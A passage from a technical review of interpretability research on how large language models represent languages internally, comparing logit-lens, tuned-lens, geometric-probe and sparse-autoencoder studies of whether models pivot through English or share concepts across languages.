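For Chinese sentences, English was stronger than Chinese in the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3, and Chinese was stronger only in the final layers. In the Chinese model Baichuan-2, English sentences decoded to Chinese in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues call Baichuan-2 Chinese-dominant, whereas Zhong and colleagues class it as balanced. Its developers have not disclosed the proportions of languages in its training data.

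In BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages with no dominant one, the lens showed no leading language in the middle layers, and the top tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. This is weak evidence about BLOOM's internal language, because Belrose and colleagues had already found that the lens fails on BLOOM. Wu and colleagues instead compared hidden states directly, using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, and the gap was largest in the middle layers, in BLOOM as in the other models. So a model can represent meaning similarly across languages even when the lens returns no readable language.

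The "semantic hub" of the title is the idea that a model maps every type of input into one shared space, which lies closest to words of its dominant language. The researchers tested this on arithmetic and code as well as natural languages. When Llama-3 completed a sum such as "8=5+", the numeral "3" and the word "three" were about equally probable until layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. The researchers also decoded Llama-2's hidden states at 6,923 commas in Python lists. In the middle layers, "and", which is how an English speaker would continue a list, scored higher than the token that actually came next. "Or" and "not" scored lower. At 540 places where a function takes an argument, the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the expression the program needed.

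The arithmetic result is only a tie between English and numerals. The code results are clearer, but Python's function and argument names are already in English, so code is not fully separate from English text.

Wu and colleagues also changed the hidden states to test whether the model uses this shared space. In one experiment, they took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's hidden states while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the difference between "Bueno" and "Malo" did in Spanish, or between "好" and "坏" in Chinese, with little loss of fluency.

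Researchers tried to lower the next number by one in sums such as "4=1+3" by adding a vector made from English number words at the plus sign. At the best strength, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in over 90% of 846 cases, adding the missing 1 to keep the sum correct. In Llama-2, adding the token vector for "start" and subtracting the one for "end" changed up to 67% of 159 calls of the form "range(end)" into "range(0, end)".

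These results are good evidence against separate machinery for each language, since a vector that comes from English would do nothing useful in a separate Chinese or Python part. They do not show that English words are a necessary step. We would expect the same outcome if the model used an interlingua, because "Good" and "好" would produce nearly the same vector, and the Chinese words did work about as well as English ones on Chinese text.

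### Aya-23 activates several languages, with English highest

Aya-23 is a family of models from Cohere, built to cover 23 languages evenly. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) ran the logit lens on Aya-23-8B in 54 translation tasks drawn from 13 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1-8B, where about 8% of the training tokens were multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2. For every layer, they summed the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each language, then compared the areas under the resulting curves.

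When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, several languages became probable in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In Llama 3.1, English was the most probable language until the last layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led in most layers, unlike in most of the adapted models in Zhong and colleagues' cloze task. This translation example is a poor test for an English pivot because English was the source language.

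Over all 54 tasks, Aya-23's probabilities differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages, but English still had a significantly higher probability than the others. Trinley and colleagues therefore consider their hypothesis, that balanced training replaces a single pivot with several active languages, only partly supported. They also found that a language's probability changed significantly for 12 of the 13 languages when it was the output language, but for only 7 when it was the input language. This is expected from a method that decodes hidden states as upcoming words.

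In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for neurons in Aya-23 that respond to sentences mixing two languages. They found these mostly in layers 27 to 31, with a spike in layer 31. They warn that such neurons distinguish mixed from unmixed text, which is not quite the same as being specific to one language.

The internal states of some newer models decode to languages other than the prompt's. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to hard science questions in English and found many Chinese tokens in the early layers of Qwen-3 and Swallow. In a third model, CAT-Thinking, the tokens were mostly Japanese.

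### Three probes on the same hidden states

All of these studies used the logit lens to identify the latent language. Bayazit and colleagues treated this identification as a measurement problem and compared the logit lens with two other probes on up to 12 models and 27 languages. For each hidden state, a probe produces a list of probabilities $q$, one for each candidate language.

To identify the language of the logit lens's tokens, the researchers used Wendler and colleagues' first-token scores where the correct word is known in every language. Ordinary text has no list of correct words, so they decoded a short continuation from the middle layer and used a program called GlotLID to identify its language. They did this once with the most probable token at each step and once with five random samples.

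The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, corrects for the fact that layers can use different coordinates. It passes the hidden state through a learned translator before applying the unembedding matrix. Leaving out the rescaling step, the formula is

$$P_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are different for each layer. Training adjusts them so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's own final prediction, by minimising the average of

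$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t P_{\text{final}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{final}}(t)}{P_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(t)}$$

This quantity is zero when the two predictions are identical. Bayazit and colleagues trained their translators on equal amounts of web text in each of 27 languages.

The third probe never decodes to words. It comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, who found only weak signs of a dominant language in the middle layers, and only for a fraction of tokens. The probe is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the hidden states of each language as a cloud of points with its own centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. Bayazit and colleagues fitted one cloud per language at every layer, using up to 100 texts in each. They first compressed the hidden states to the directions that account for 98% of their variance. For a new hidden state, compressed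 to $x$, the probability of language $k$ is its cloud's density at that point divided by the total:

$$q(k) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

Four measures summarise the probes' output. Suppose that, for a hidden state from a French question, one probe assigns 0.5 to French, 0.3 to English and 0.2 to Spanish, while a second probe ranks English first.

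| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread, here over languages instead of tokens | About 1.5 bits |
| Dominance | The highest probability of any language | 0.5 |
| Pivot rate | Share of prompts where the top language is not the language of the task | The first probe finds no pivot; the second does |
| Agreement | Share of prompts where two probes have the same top language | They disagree |

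A "pivot" in this sense need not involve English, and the language that comes first may have only a narrow lead. The pivot rate also rises with the number of candidate languages, because there are more ways for another language to come first.

### English under one probe, the prompt's language under another

Bayazit and colleagues first tested single-word translation, using 16,146 prompts among nine languages other than English. Under the logit lens, English words had a relatively high probability across the layers of Llama-2-7B. Their probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, a Swiss model built for many languages, where the target language also became probable earlier. With this one probe and task, English became less probable as models became more multilingual.

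They then used 882 questions from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, in ten languages other than English. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave English much more probability than it had in the single-word tasks, while the tuned lens gave most of the probability to the language of the question. The geometric probe also favoured the language of the question over English, most clearly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The five models below are ordered by accuracy on INCLUDE, which the researchers used to measure how multilingual a model is.

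| Model | Accuracy | Decoding through the logit lens | Geometric probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English stays probable through most layers | Languages mix early and separate again later; pivots go to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Keeps a bias toward English | Languages stay apart in nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Less English than Llama-2 | Mixes early; pivots to English rise sharply, then fall |
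| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | Strong English | Already favours the language of the question |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Little English | Languages stay mixed until the late layers; almost no pivots to English, but many to other languages |

Llama-3.1 shows the conflict most clearly. It appears to work in English when examined with a logit lens, but in the language of the question when examined with the geometric probe. Both probes find little English in Apertus, though the geometric probe sometimes ranks first a language that is neither English nor the language of the question.

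OLMo-2 and Llama-2 were both trained mainly on English, but the geometric probe gives very different results for them. How multilingual a model is therefore does not determine its probe results. The topic of the questions mattered less, and the curves kept their shape across science, social science and the humanities.

Bayazit and colleagues ran the probes on ten public checkpoints (copies saved during training) each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. This time they counted a pivot only if the other language had a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint and found few pivots. The language of the decoded text took the first 20–30% of the training covered to become clear-cut, and pivots in that text were moderately common and slowly increased. In Apertus, the results of both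 probes changed abruptly between roughly 20% and 40%, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. The two probes seldom gave the same top language at any stage, especially in Apertus.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, produced much smaller changes than those between checkpoints, and no consistent shift toward English. The researchers had expected it to push models toward English because the examples it uses are often less multilingual than the original training text.

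### How each probe can mislead

The logit lens may exaggerate English for several reasons. One is that it favors certain tokens regardless of the input. Wu and colleagues found this bias in a test of grammatical roles, where Llama-3's hidden states almost always decoded to "agent" ahead of "recipient" or "theme", whichever role was correct. The correct role ranked first only after they subtracted each word's average probability. Nobody makes that correction when decoding for language, so a constant bias toward English words would look just like an English pivot.

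Decoding free text adds to the problem because junk tokens affect the result, which they don't when the lens is used only to compare known translations. Bayazit and colleagues found the decoded text hard to interpret for some models. The language identifier still has to divide its probability among the candidate languages, and garbled text in Latin letters could easily count as English. An English first token may also lead to more English.

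The tuned lens has the opposite weakness, because it can translate a word that the model has not yet translated. Suppose layer 20 represents "white" together with a signal that the answer should be in French. The logit lens would return "white". The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, "blanche", so training rewards it for turning the combination into "blanche". A simple transformation can be enough for this, since Zhong and colleagues' average shift turned Swallow's decoded words from English into Japanese, and a tuned lens can learn a shift like that.

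Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, and Bayazit and colleagues think the same problem may explain their own results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. However, Belrose and colleagues showed that the tuned lens is much less biased toward particular tokens than the logit lens. So some of the English that the logit lens shows and the tuned lens doesn't may never have been in the hidden state, and so far there is no way to tell how much.

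The language of the text used to fit a lens can also change which language a hidden state appears to be in. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens, a readout based on average causal effects, to 100 English texts and another to 100 Chinese texts. In the model Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted to different texts in the same language differed on only 1–10% of prompts. Translators similar to the tuned lens also disagreed when one was fitted to English and the other to Chinese. The disagreement did not appear for digits and proper nouns, which are the same in both languages.

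The geometric probe is poorly suited to detecting a pivot because its French cloud at layer 20 consists of hidden states of French text at that layer. If the model had translated all French text into English by then, the French cloud would lie on top of the English one, and the probe could not confidently classify the text as either language. If any consistent trace of French remained, the probe could still confidently classify the text as French. Its low rate of English pivots is therefore weak evidence that there is no English pivot.

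Its reports of early mixing are also open to doubt. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied a measure built on the same mixture model and the same 98% compression. Hidden states often point in nearly the same direction, with most of their variance in very few dimensions. In larger BLOOM models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, just two dimensions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layers where languages appeared most mixed. Classifiers trained to identify the language of a hidden state did no better than chance from those two dimensions, but were right 96–99% of the time from the discarded ones. The languages only appeared mixed because the information that separates them had moved to dimensions that the compression discards.

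Bayazit and colleagues did not test any of these models, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened in them. Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, where languages mixed under the geometric probe, would be worth checking.

### What a readout can establish without a ground truth

Because there is no ground truth for a model's latent language, Bayazit and colleagues write that their work "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". They tested one geometric probe, mostly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and made no interventions.

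Successfully reading information out of a model's hidden states shows that the information is present, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because hidden states can affect the output without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which push a model to perform a particular task when added to its hidden states. Even in the model where the tuned lens helped most, it raised the share of decoded tokens that matched the correct output only from 3.4% to 5.3%.

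With the same probe, the logit lens, Llama-2 decodes to English, LLM-jp to Japanese, and Baichuan-2 to Chinese even when it processes English. A lens that always favoured English would not produce this pattern. A lens that favoured whichever tokens were common in training would produce much of it, but not LLM-jp's switch between English and Japanese. The models also differ in vocabulary, size and training method, so attributing the difference in decoded language to training text requires models trained specifically for the comparison.

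Another approach is to check a probe against behaviour. Holmström and colleagues gave 21 models extra training on English tasks and tested them on the same tasks in other languages. They compared the scores with four measures of how much a model shares between languages. The measure that correlated best with the scores counts how often the five nearest neighbours of each hidden state come from other languages. Its rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.52 for the measure based on the mixture model. The mixture-model measure gave 0.03 for both the multilingual XGLM-4.5B and the English-centric OPT-6.7B, although XGLM scored 0.55 on the tests and OPT 0.41. The researchers do not regard these test scores as a ground truth either. The nearest-neighbour measure can only show that languages share a representation, not whether that representation is closer to English.

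A readout is most convincing when an intervention gives the same result. *Language Defaults Before Content* decoded one model while it prepared to write in various languages. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, common English words such as "the" had a total probability of 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 at layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or below until layer 23 and then rose to 0.97. Activation patching on the same prompts showed each phase starting at mostly the same layers. In that model, at least, the English phase in the readout coincides with a change that affects the output.

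## Features shared across languages and their growth with model size

Decoding a hidden state into words always produces words of some language, even if the state represents something that isn't specific to any language. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether the features active on "snow" are also active on "neige" and "雪". Several groups have done this since 2025, and most found many shared features, mainly in the middle layers. Their results differ on whether sharing increases with model size.

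### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state $x$ of, say, 4,096 numbers and converts it into a much longer list of activations $f$, one per feature. It then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some degree. The vector $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt hidden state. In the simplest version, training minimises

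$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second term, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher sets, penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, for example the top 128. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used autoencoders with a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-3-27B. In one middle layer, only about 22 of these features were active at the end of a typical sentence.

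The autoencoder is trained without language labels. If the hidden states for "snow" and "neige" share a direction, it can represent both with one feature, which leaves more of its dictionary for other concepts. Otherwise it needs a separate feature for each word.

Researchers test whether languages share features by running the same text through a model in several languages and comparing which features are active. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used parallel sentences in ten languages to score how much more strongly each feature activates for one language than for the others. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, most languages had one feature that scored far above the rest.

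A feature that is active in every language does not necessarily represent a meaning. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features of Llama-3.1-8B that were active in all 100 sentences of a language. Nearly all of these features were also active in every one of a set of random token strings, and many seemed to respond to punctuation or whitespace. Removing the features that were active in all the random strings left fewer than five per language.

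The snow feature would never appear in such a test, since few sentences mention snow. But the result means a language-independent feature should be active on translations of a text and inactive on unrelated text. Ideally, changing the feature would also have the same effect in every language.

### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) applied these tests to grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained one sparse autoencoder on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and another on layer 16 of Aya-23-8B. Their sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection with grammatical labels on every word, and covered the 23 languages Aya-23 supports.

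For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's hidden states. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score $m$:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{without}} - f_i^{\text{with}}\big)$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the score is to the feature. The bracket is the change in the feature between a sentence with the concept and a similar one without it. The researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each language and compared the lists.

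For the same concept, the lists of most influential features in different languages overlapped by up to 50%. The overlap was larger for concepts that many languages have, such as number. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. This does not fit well with the idea that Llama-3 pivots through English words, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. However, the feature may partly track whether people are male or female, which English pronouns do distinguish.

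Next, the researchers removed the features that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama-3, the classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. When the researchers removed only the most widely shared quarter of those features, performance fell to 64%. A small group of features common to many languages therefore carried most of the information the classifiers used.

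This does not establish that the model uses those features when it writes. To test that, Brinkmann and colleagues picked one feature for each concept and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation while Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the concept in the translation, for example from present tense to past, and it rarely affected the other grammatical concepts.

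For some concepts, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some translations turned into nonsense. A few features that strongly influenced the classifiers seemed to have little effect on what the model wrote. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one feature can serve the same function in several languages, but weaker evidence of how much the feature affects the output at its normal strength.

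Overlap was about as high in Llama-3, whose training text was more than 90% English, as in Aya-23. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the internal lingua franca may be concepts rather than English words, although they expect these concepts to be biased toward how they are used in English.

### Counting the features that translations have in common

Grammatical concepts are a small part of what a text means. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared all the features that a text activates, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets for two languages, their overlap is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either:

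$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a made-up example, an English paragraph activates 200 features in some layer, its French translation activates 180, and 120 are active in both. The two versions together activate 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 different features, so the overlap is 120/260 ≈ 0.46.

Part of that overlap has nothing to do with meaning, because features for commas or for a formal style would be active in almost any pair of texts. So Lindsey and colleagues also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph activated 180 features and shared 50 of them with the English paragraph's 200, the two would activate 200 + 180 − 50 = 330 different features, and the baseline would be 50/330 = 0.15. The gap between 0.46 and 0.15 would come from the shared content, including any names and numbers.

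In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. We would expect this if the first layers assemble words from tokens and the last ones choose tokens to output. The position of the peak varies between models. In Gemma-3-27B, Karne found it in the lower-middle layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, the features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Suppressing the features common to all 15 made the model worse at predicting text in every language, by similar amounts.

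Lindsey and colleagues also ran the comparison on a smaller model and found less overlap than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

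The larger gain may not be due to script, since Chinese also differs from English and French in vocabulary and grammar. Karne separated script from these other differences using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The test used 300 sentences and compared the features active at the last token, averaged over all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Overlap |
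|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing the script reduced the overlap less than rewording the sentence did, and switching to a closely related language reduced it most. If Claude works similarly, the gain for Chinese probably has more to do with the distance between languages than with their scripts. English and French also have many similar words, so even a small model could share features between them without representing much meaning.

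High overlap between the features active in different languages is strong evidence against separate mechanisms for each language. But a model that internally converted its input into English would also show high overlap, because French and Chinese texts would both activate its features for English words.

The overlap also grows with the length of the text, as Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found when they revisited the experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Stray activations might simply accumulate until the sets look alike, or the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads. To separate these explanations, they compared the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the overlap between the last sentences, which are about as long.

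Features overlapped more between last sentences than between first sentences for related paragraphs, and less for unrelated ones. A representation that grows more specific to the topic would produce this pattern, but stray activations would not. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Even so, the results are a reason not to compare overlap figures from studies that used texts of different lengths.

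### Whether larger models share more

Anthropic says that shared circuitry increases with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in more than size. A doubling is also hard to interpret without the underlying values, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 would be much less impressive than one from 0.3 to 0.6.

Tokenization is one possible confound. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models whose tokenizers covered different numbers of languages. English and German sentences first reached an alignment score of 0.90 at layer 13 with a tokenizer for 419 languages, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with tokenizers for 20, five and two languages, respectively.

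Sharing across languages may also depend on the amount of training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that even models trained separately on one language each become more similar as their training text grows from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Larger models are usually trained on more text, so their greater sharing could come from the text rather than the number of parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that the mixture of languages also matters.

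Karne's study covers more sizes within one model family. Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters all showed the same ordering of script, language and meaning. Even in the smallest model, the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases was well above the baseline. Karne describes the pattern as robust to scale rather than growing with it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) ran a much narrower test, looking for features common to a planted French trigger and a planted German one. It found none in a model with 1 billion parameters, but some in 13 of 27 layers of a model with 8 billion.

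*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compared five models on school maths problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved in all six languages. They trained autoencoders with 128 active features at each position and measured how many of those features two languages shared on the same problem.

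| Model | Problems kept | Hidden states used to train the autoencoders | Active features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 1.95 million | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 151 and 202 | 2.77 and 5.42 million | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 63 | 1.18 million | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 0.79 million | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models had very similar results even though one is more than twice the size of the other, while models of nearly equal size had very different results. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. However, their models only span 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so they could easily have missed a trend over a wider range.

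The differences between families also look suspiciously large. When both texts have the same number of active features, a shared fraction $\varphi$ corresponds to an overlap of

$$J = \frac{\varphi}{2-\varphi}$$

Gemma's 87–96% would then be an overlap of 0.77–0.92, and Llama's 4–6% only 0.02–0.03. Karne also tested a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its overlaps were lower than Gemma's, but the gap was much smaller, at 0.48 against 0.73 for a change of script. In Bogdanov and Huang's study, the models with the least sharing also had the least data for training an autoencoder. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma shared more than Qwen with less data. Some of Gemma's shared features may be active on almost any text.

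Feature sharing across languages plausibly increases with model size, particularly between very small and medium-sized models. But most of the evidence comes from comparing pairs of models, and the comparison across three sizes of Gemma gives little support for the trend.

### Larger models and the language of the prompt

One study seems to point in the opposite direction. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). They applied the logit lens at every fourth layer and compared the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language with that of their English translations:

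$$r_\ell = \log \frac{p_\ell(\text{choices in the prompt's language})}{p_\ell(\text{choices in English})}$$

In the smaller models, English was more probable than the prompt's language in the middle layers ($r_\ell < 0$). The larger models gave more probability to the prompt's language. In Gemma 2 27B, that language was more probable than English from layer 22 onward.

Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to leave the shared space and work in a separate subspace for each language. They argue that this is a drawback, because models tended to answer less accurately in languages with a higher $r_\ell$, and those languages tended to benefit less from what the model got right in other languages. For Qwen 2.5, the correlation between $r_\ell$ and this benefit weakened from −0.5 in the smallest model to 0 in the largest on a reading test, but stayed at about −0.9 or below at every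 size on a test of common sense.

The conclusion assumes that closeness to English words indicates that a model uses a shared space. That is reasonable if the shared space favours English. But if larger models developed a space that favoured no language, English words would lose their advantage and $r_\ell$ would rise, even though the model shared more across languages. The prompts also contained the answer choices in the same language as the prompt, so $r_\ell$ could rise just because larger models are better at copying.

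The relationship with size also varies between model families. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like the larger models, while Gemma 2 9B behaved like the smaller ones. Wendler and colleagues found that English appeared before the target language in Llama-2 at both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### Separate spaces for each language

Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked whether models keep languages apart, filter them through a dominant language or give them a common core, and concluded that models mainly keep languages apart. The study used 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages and compared two text-generating models, BLOOM (1.7 billion parameters) and mGPT (1.3 billion), with multilingual BERT and the similar XLM-R. Its "features" are the individual numbers in a hidden state, not the features of a sparse autoencoder.

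One of Basirat's measures is how much a hidden state $X$ helps a classifier to identify the language $Y$:

$$I = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the language without the hidden state, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is its uncertainty with it. The result is 0 if the hidden state doesn't help identify the language and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. In BLOOM and mGPT, this value rose through the layers. In multilingual BERT and XLM-R, it fell after the second layer and recovered only near the top, which Basirat interprets as a sign of some sharing across languages in the middle layers.

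A hidden state can share most of its content with other languages and still show which language the text is in. Suppose a French sentence activates 100 features, 90 for its meaning and 10 that are active only on French. Its English translation activates the same 90, plus 10 that are active only on English. The two sentences share 90 of the 110 features, or 82%, yet any one of the 10 French features is enough to identify the language. Those 10 could also make French words score higher than English ones under the logit lens. The results from Anthropic, Lim and colleagues, and Basirat could therefore all be true of the same hidden state.

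Wong and colleagues' work suggests that this example is realistic. Removing just the two strongest features specific to a language in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B made the model clearly worse at predicting text in that language, with almost no effect on other languages. The exception was English, where removing the features had almost no effect even on English text. Wu and colleagues found that BLOOM itself also gives translations similar representations.

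Basirat also tested whether hidden states identify a word's language and part of speech together, and found that those of BLOOM and mGPT did so better in higher layers. Basirat takes this to mean that the models handle grammar inside a separate space for each language. But a classifier that can detect both a word's language and its part of speech can detect "French noun" whether or not French and English nouns share a representation. A better test is to train a part-of-speech classifier on one language and try it on another, much as Pires and colleagues did with multilingual BERT.

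A third measure is the share of values in a hidden state whose contribution to predicting the next word differs between languages by a statistically significant amount. In BLOOM, this share was about 40–50% even for languages missing from its training data. But with roughly 20,000 words per language, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations is enough to be significant, so many of these differences could be tiny.

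The studies mostly measure different things and do not contradict each other on whether shared features exist. They disagree about how scale affects sharing, since Anthropic reports more of it in a larger model and Lim and colleagues report a move away from it. None of them both counted shared features and applied the logit lens in the same models at several sizes, which would be the obvious way to resolve this disagreement.

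### How the results depend on the way researchers find features

The text used to train an autoencoder affects which features it can find. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English collection, and checked that it could also rebuild hidden states from other languages. Still, an autoencoder trained on very little Turkish is unlikely to learn features found only in Turkish. Features it hasn't learned cannot be counted as language-specific, so the measured proportion of shared features may be too high.

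Overlap also depends on the size of the dictionary. It fell in every comparison when Karne used 262,000 features instead of 16,384, although the order of the comparisons stayed the same. Counting features active anywhere in the sentence, as Anthropic did with its paragraphs, raised overlap close to 1 in Karne's setup and no longer cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Anthropic's own baseline suggests that its measurements did not have this problem, but the absolute numbers clearly depend on such choices.

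Bogdanov and Huang changed the amount of sharing without modifying the models. They trained a second set of autoencoders with an extra reward for giving similar activations to the same maths problem in any language. In Phi-3-mini, this raised the shared fraction from 1–17% to 9–39%.

They then tested whether the shared features were interchangeable. While the model reasoned in one language, they replaced the features' values with those from another language and measured how much its next-word prediction changed. For each shared feature, the swaps changed the predictions of both Qwen models less with the new autoencoders than with the old ones, at every layer tested. In Gemma, the swaps changed the predictions more with the new autoencoders at all 16 layers, even though the representations had become more similar by a standard measure. So two languages can activate the same feature without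 using it in the same way.

Features can also be only partly shared across languages. Karne chose good candidates for language-independent features, which were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase and had automatically written labels describing a topic, such as "political leaders". At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, these features were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

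The English figure is biased upward because Karne selected the features using English and Russian. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is harder to dismiss, since the sentences are otherwise identical. Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of these forms in the training text, so a feature that looks language-independent in English, French and Chinese may be much less reliable in a language that is rare in that text.

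A feature that appears in many settings does not necessarily affect the model's output in them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features that help Gemma 2 translate and found 22 that recurred in all four combinations of prompt language and translation direction. The researchers then tested each feature by amplifying it and by removing it. Only one had the expected effect, improving translations when amplified and harming them when removed. The effects of the other 21 were small, inconsistent or both.

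## Changing the concept and the language separately

If a researcher replaces part of a hidden state and the model's answer changes from "lemon" to "book", the later layers must have used that part. Neither a readout nor a feature count can establish this.

An intervention can also refute a shared code. Suppose a model is translating the French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese, and a researcher replaces its hidden states for "citron" with those for the German "Buch" (book) from another run. The model should write "书", the Chinese for book, if French and German share a code, and nonsense if they have separate codes. It would also cast doubt on a shared code if concept and language always changed together, for instance if inserting "Buch" always pulled the answer toward German.

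A model that pivots through English would pass these tests too, so the experiments below mainly test whether each language has its own code.

### Lemon in Italian and book in Chinese

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B on pairs of translation prompts in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, the later version of *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*. The source prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt might ask it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt gave five examples and ended with an open quotation mark. The researchers copied the hidden state at that mark from the source run into the target run, at a single layer each time, and let the model complete the target prompt.

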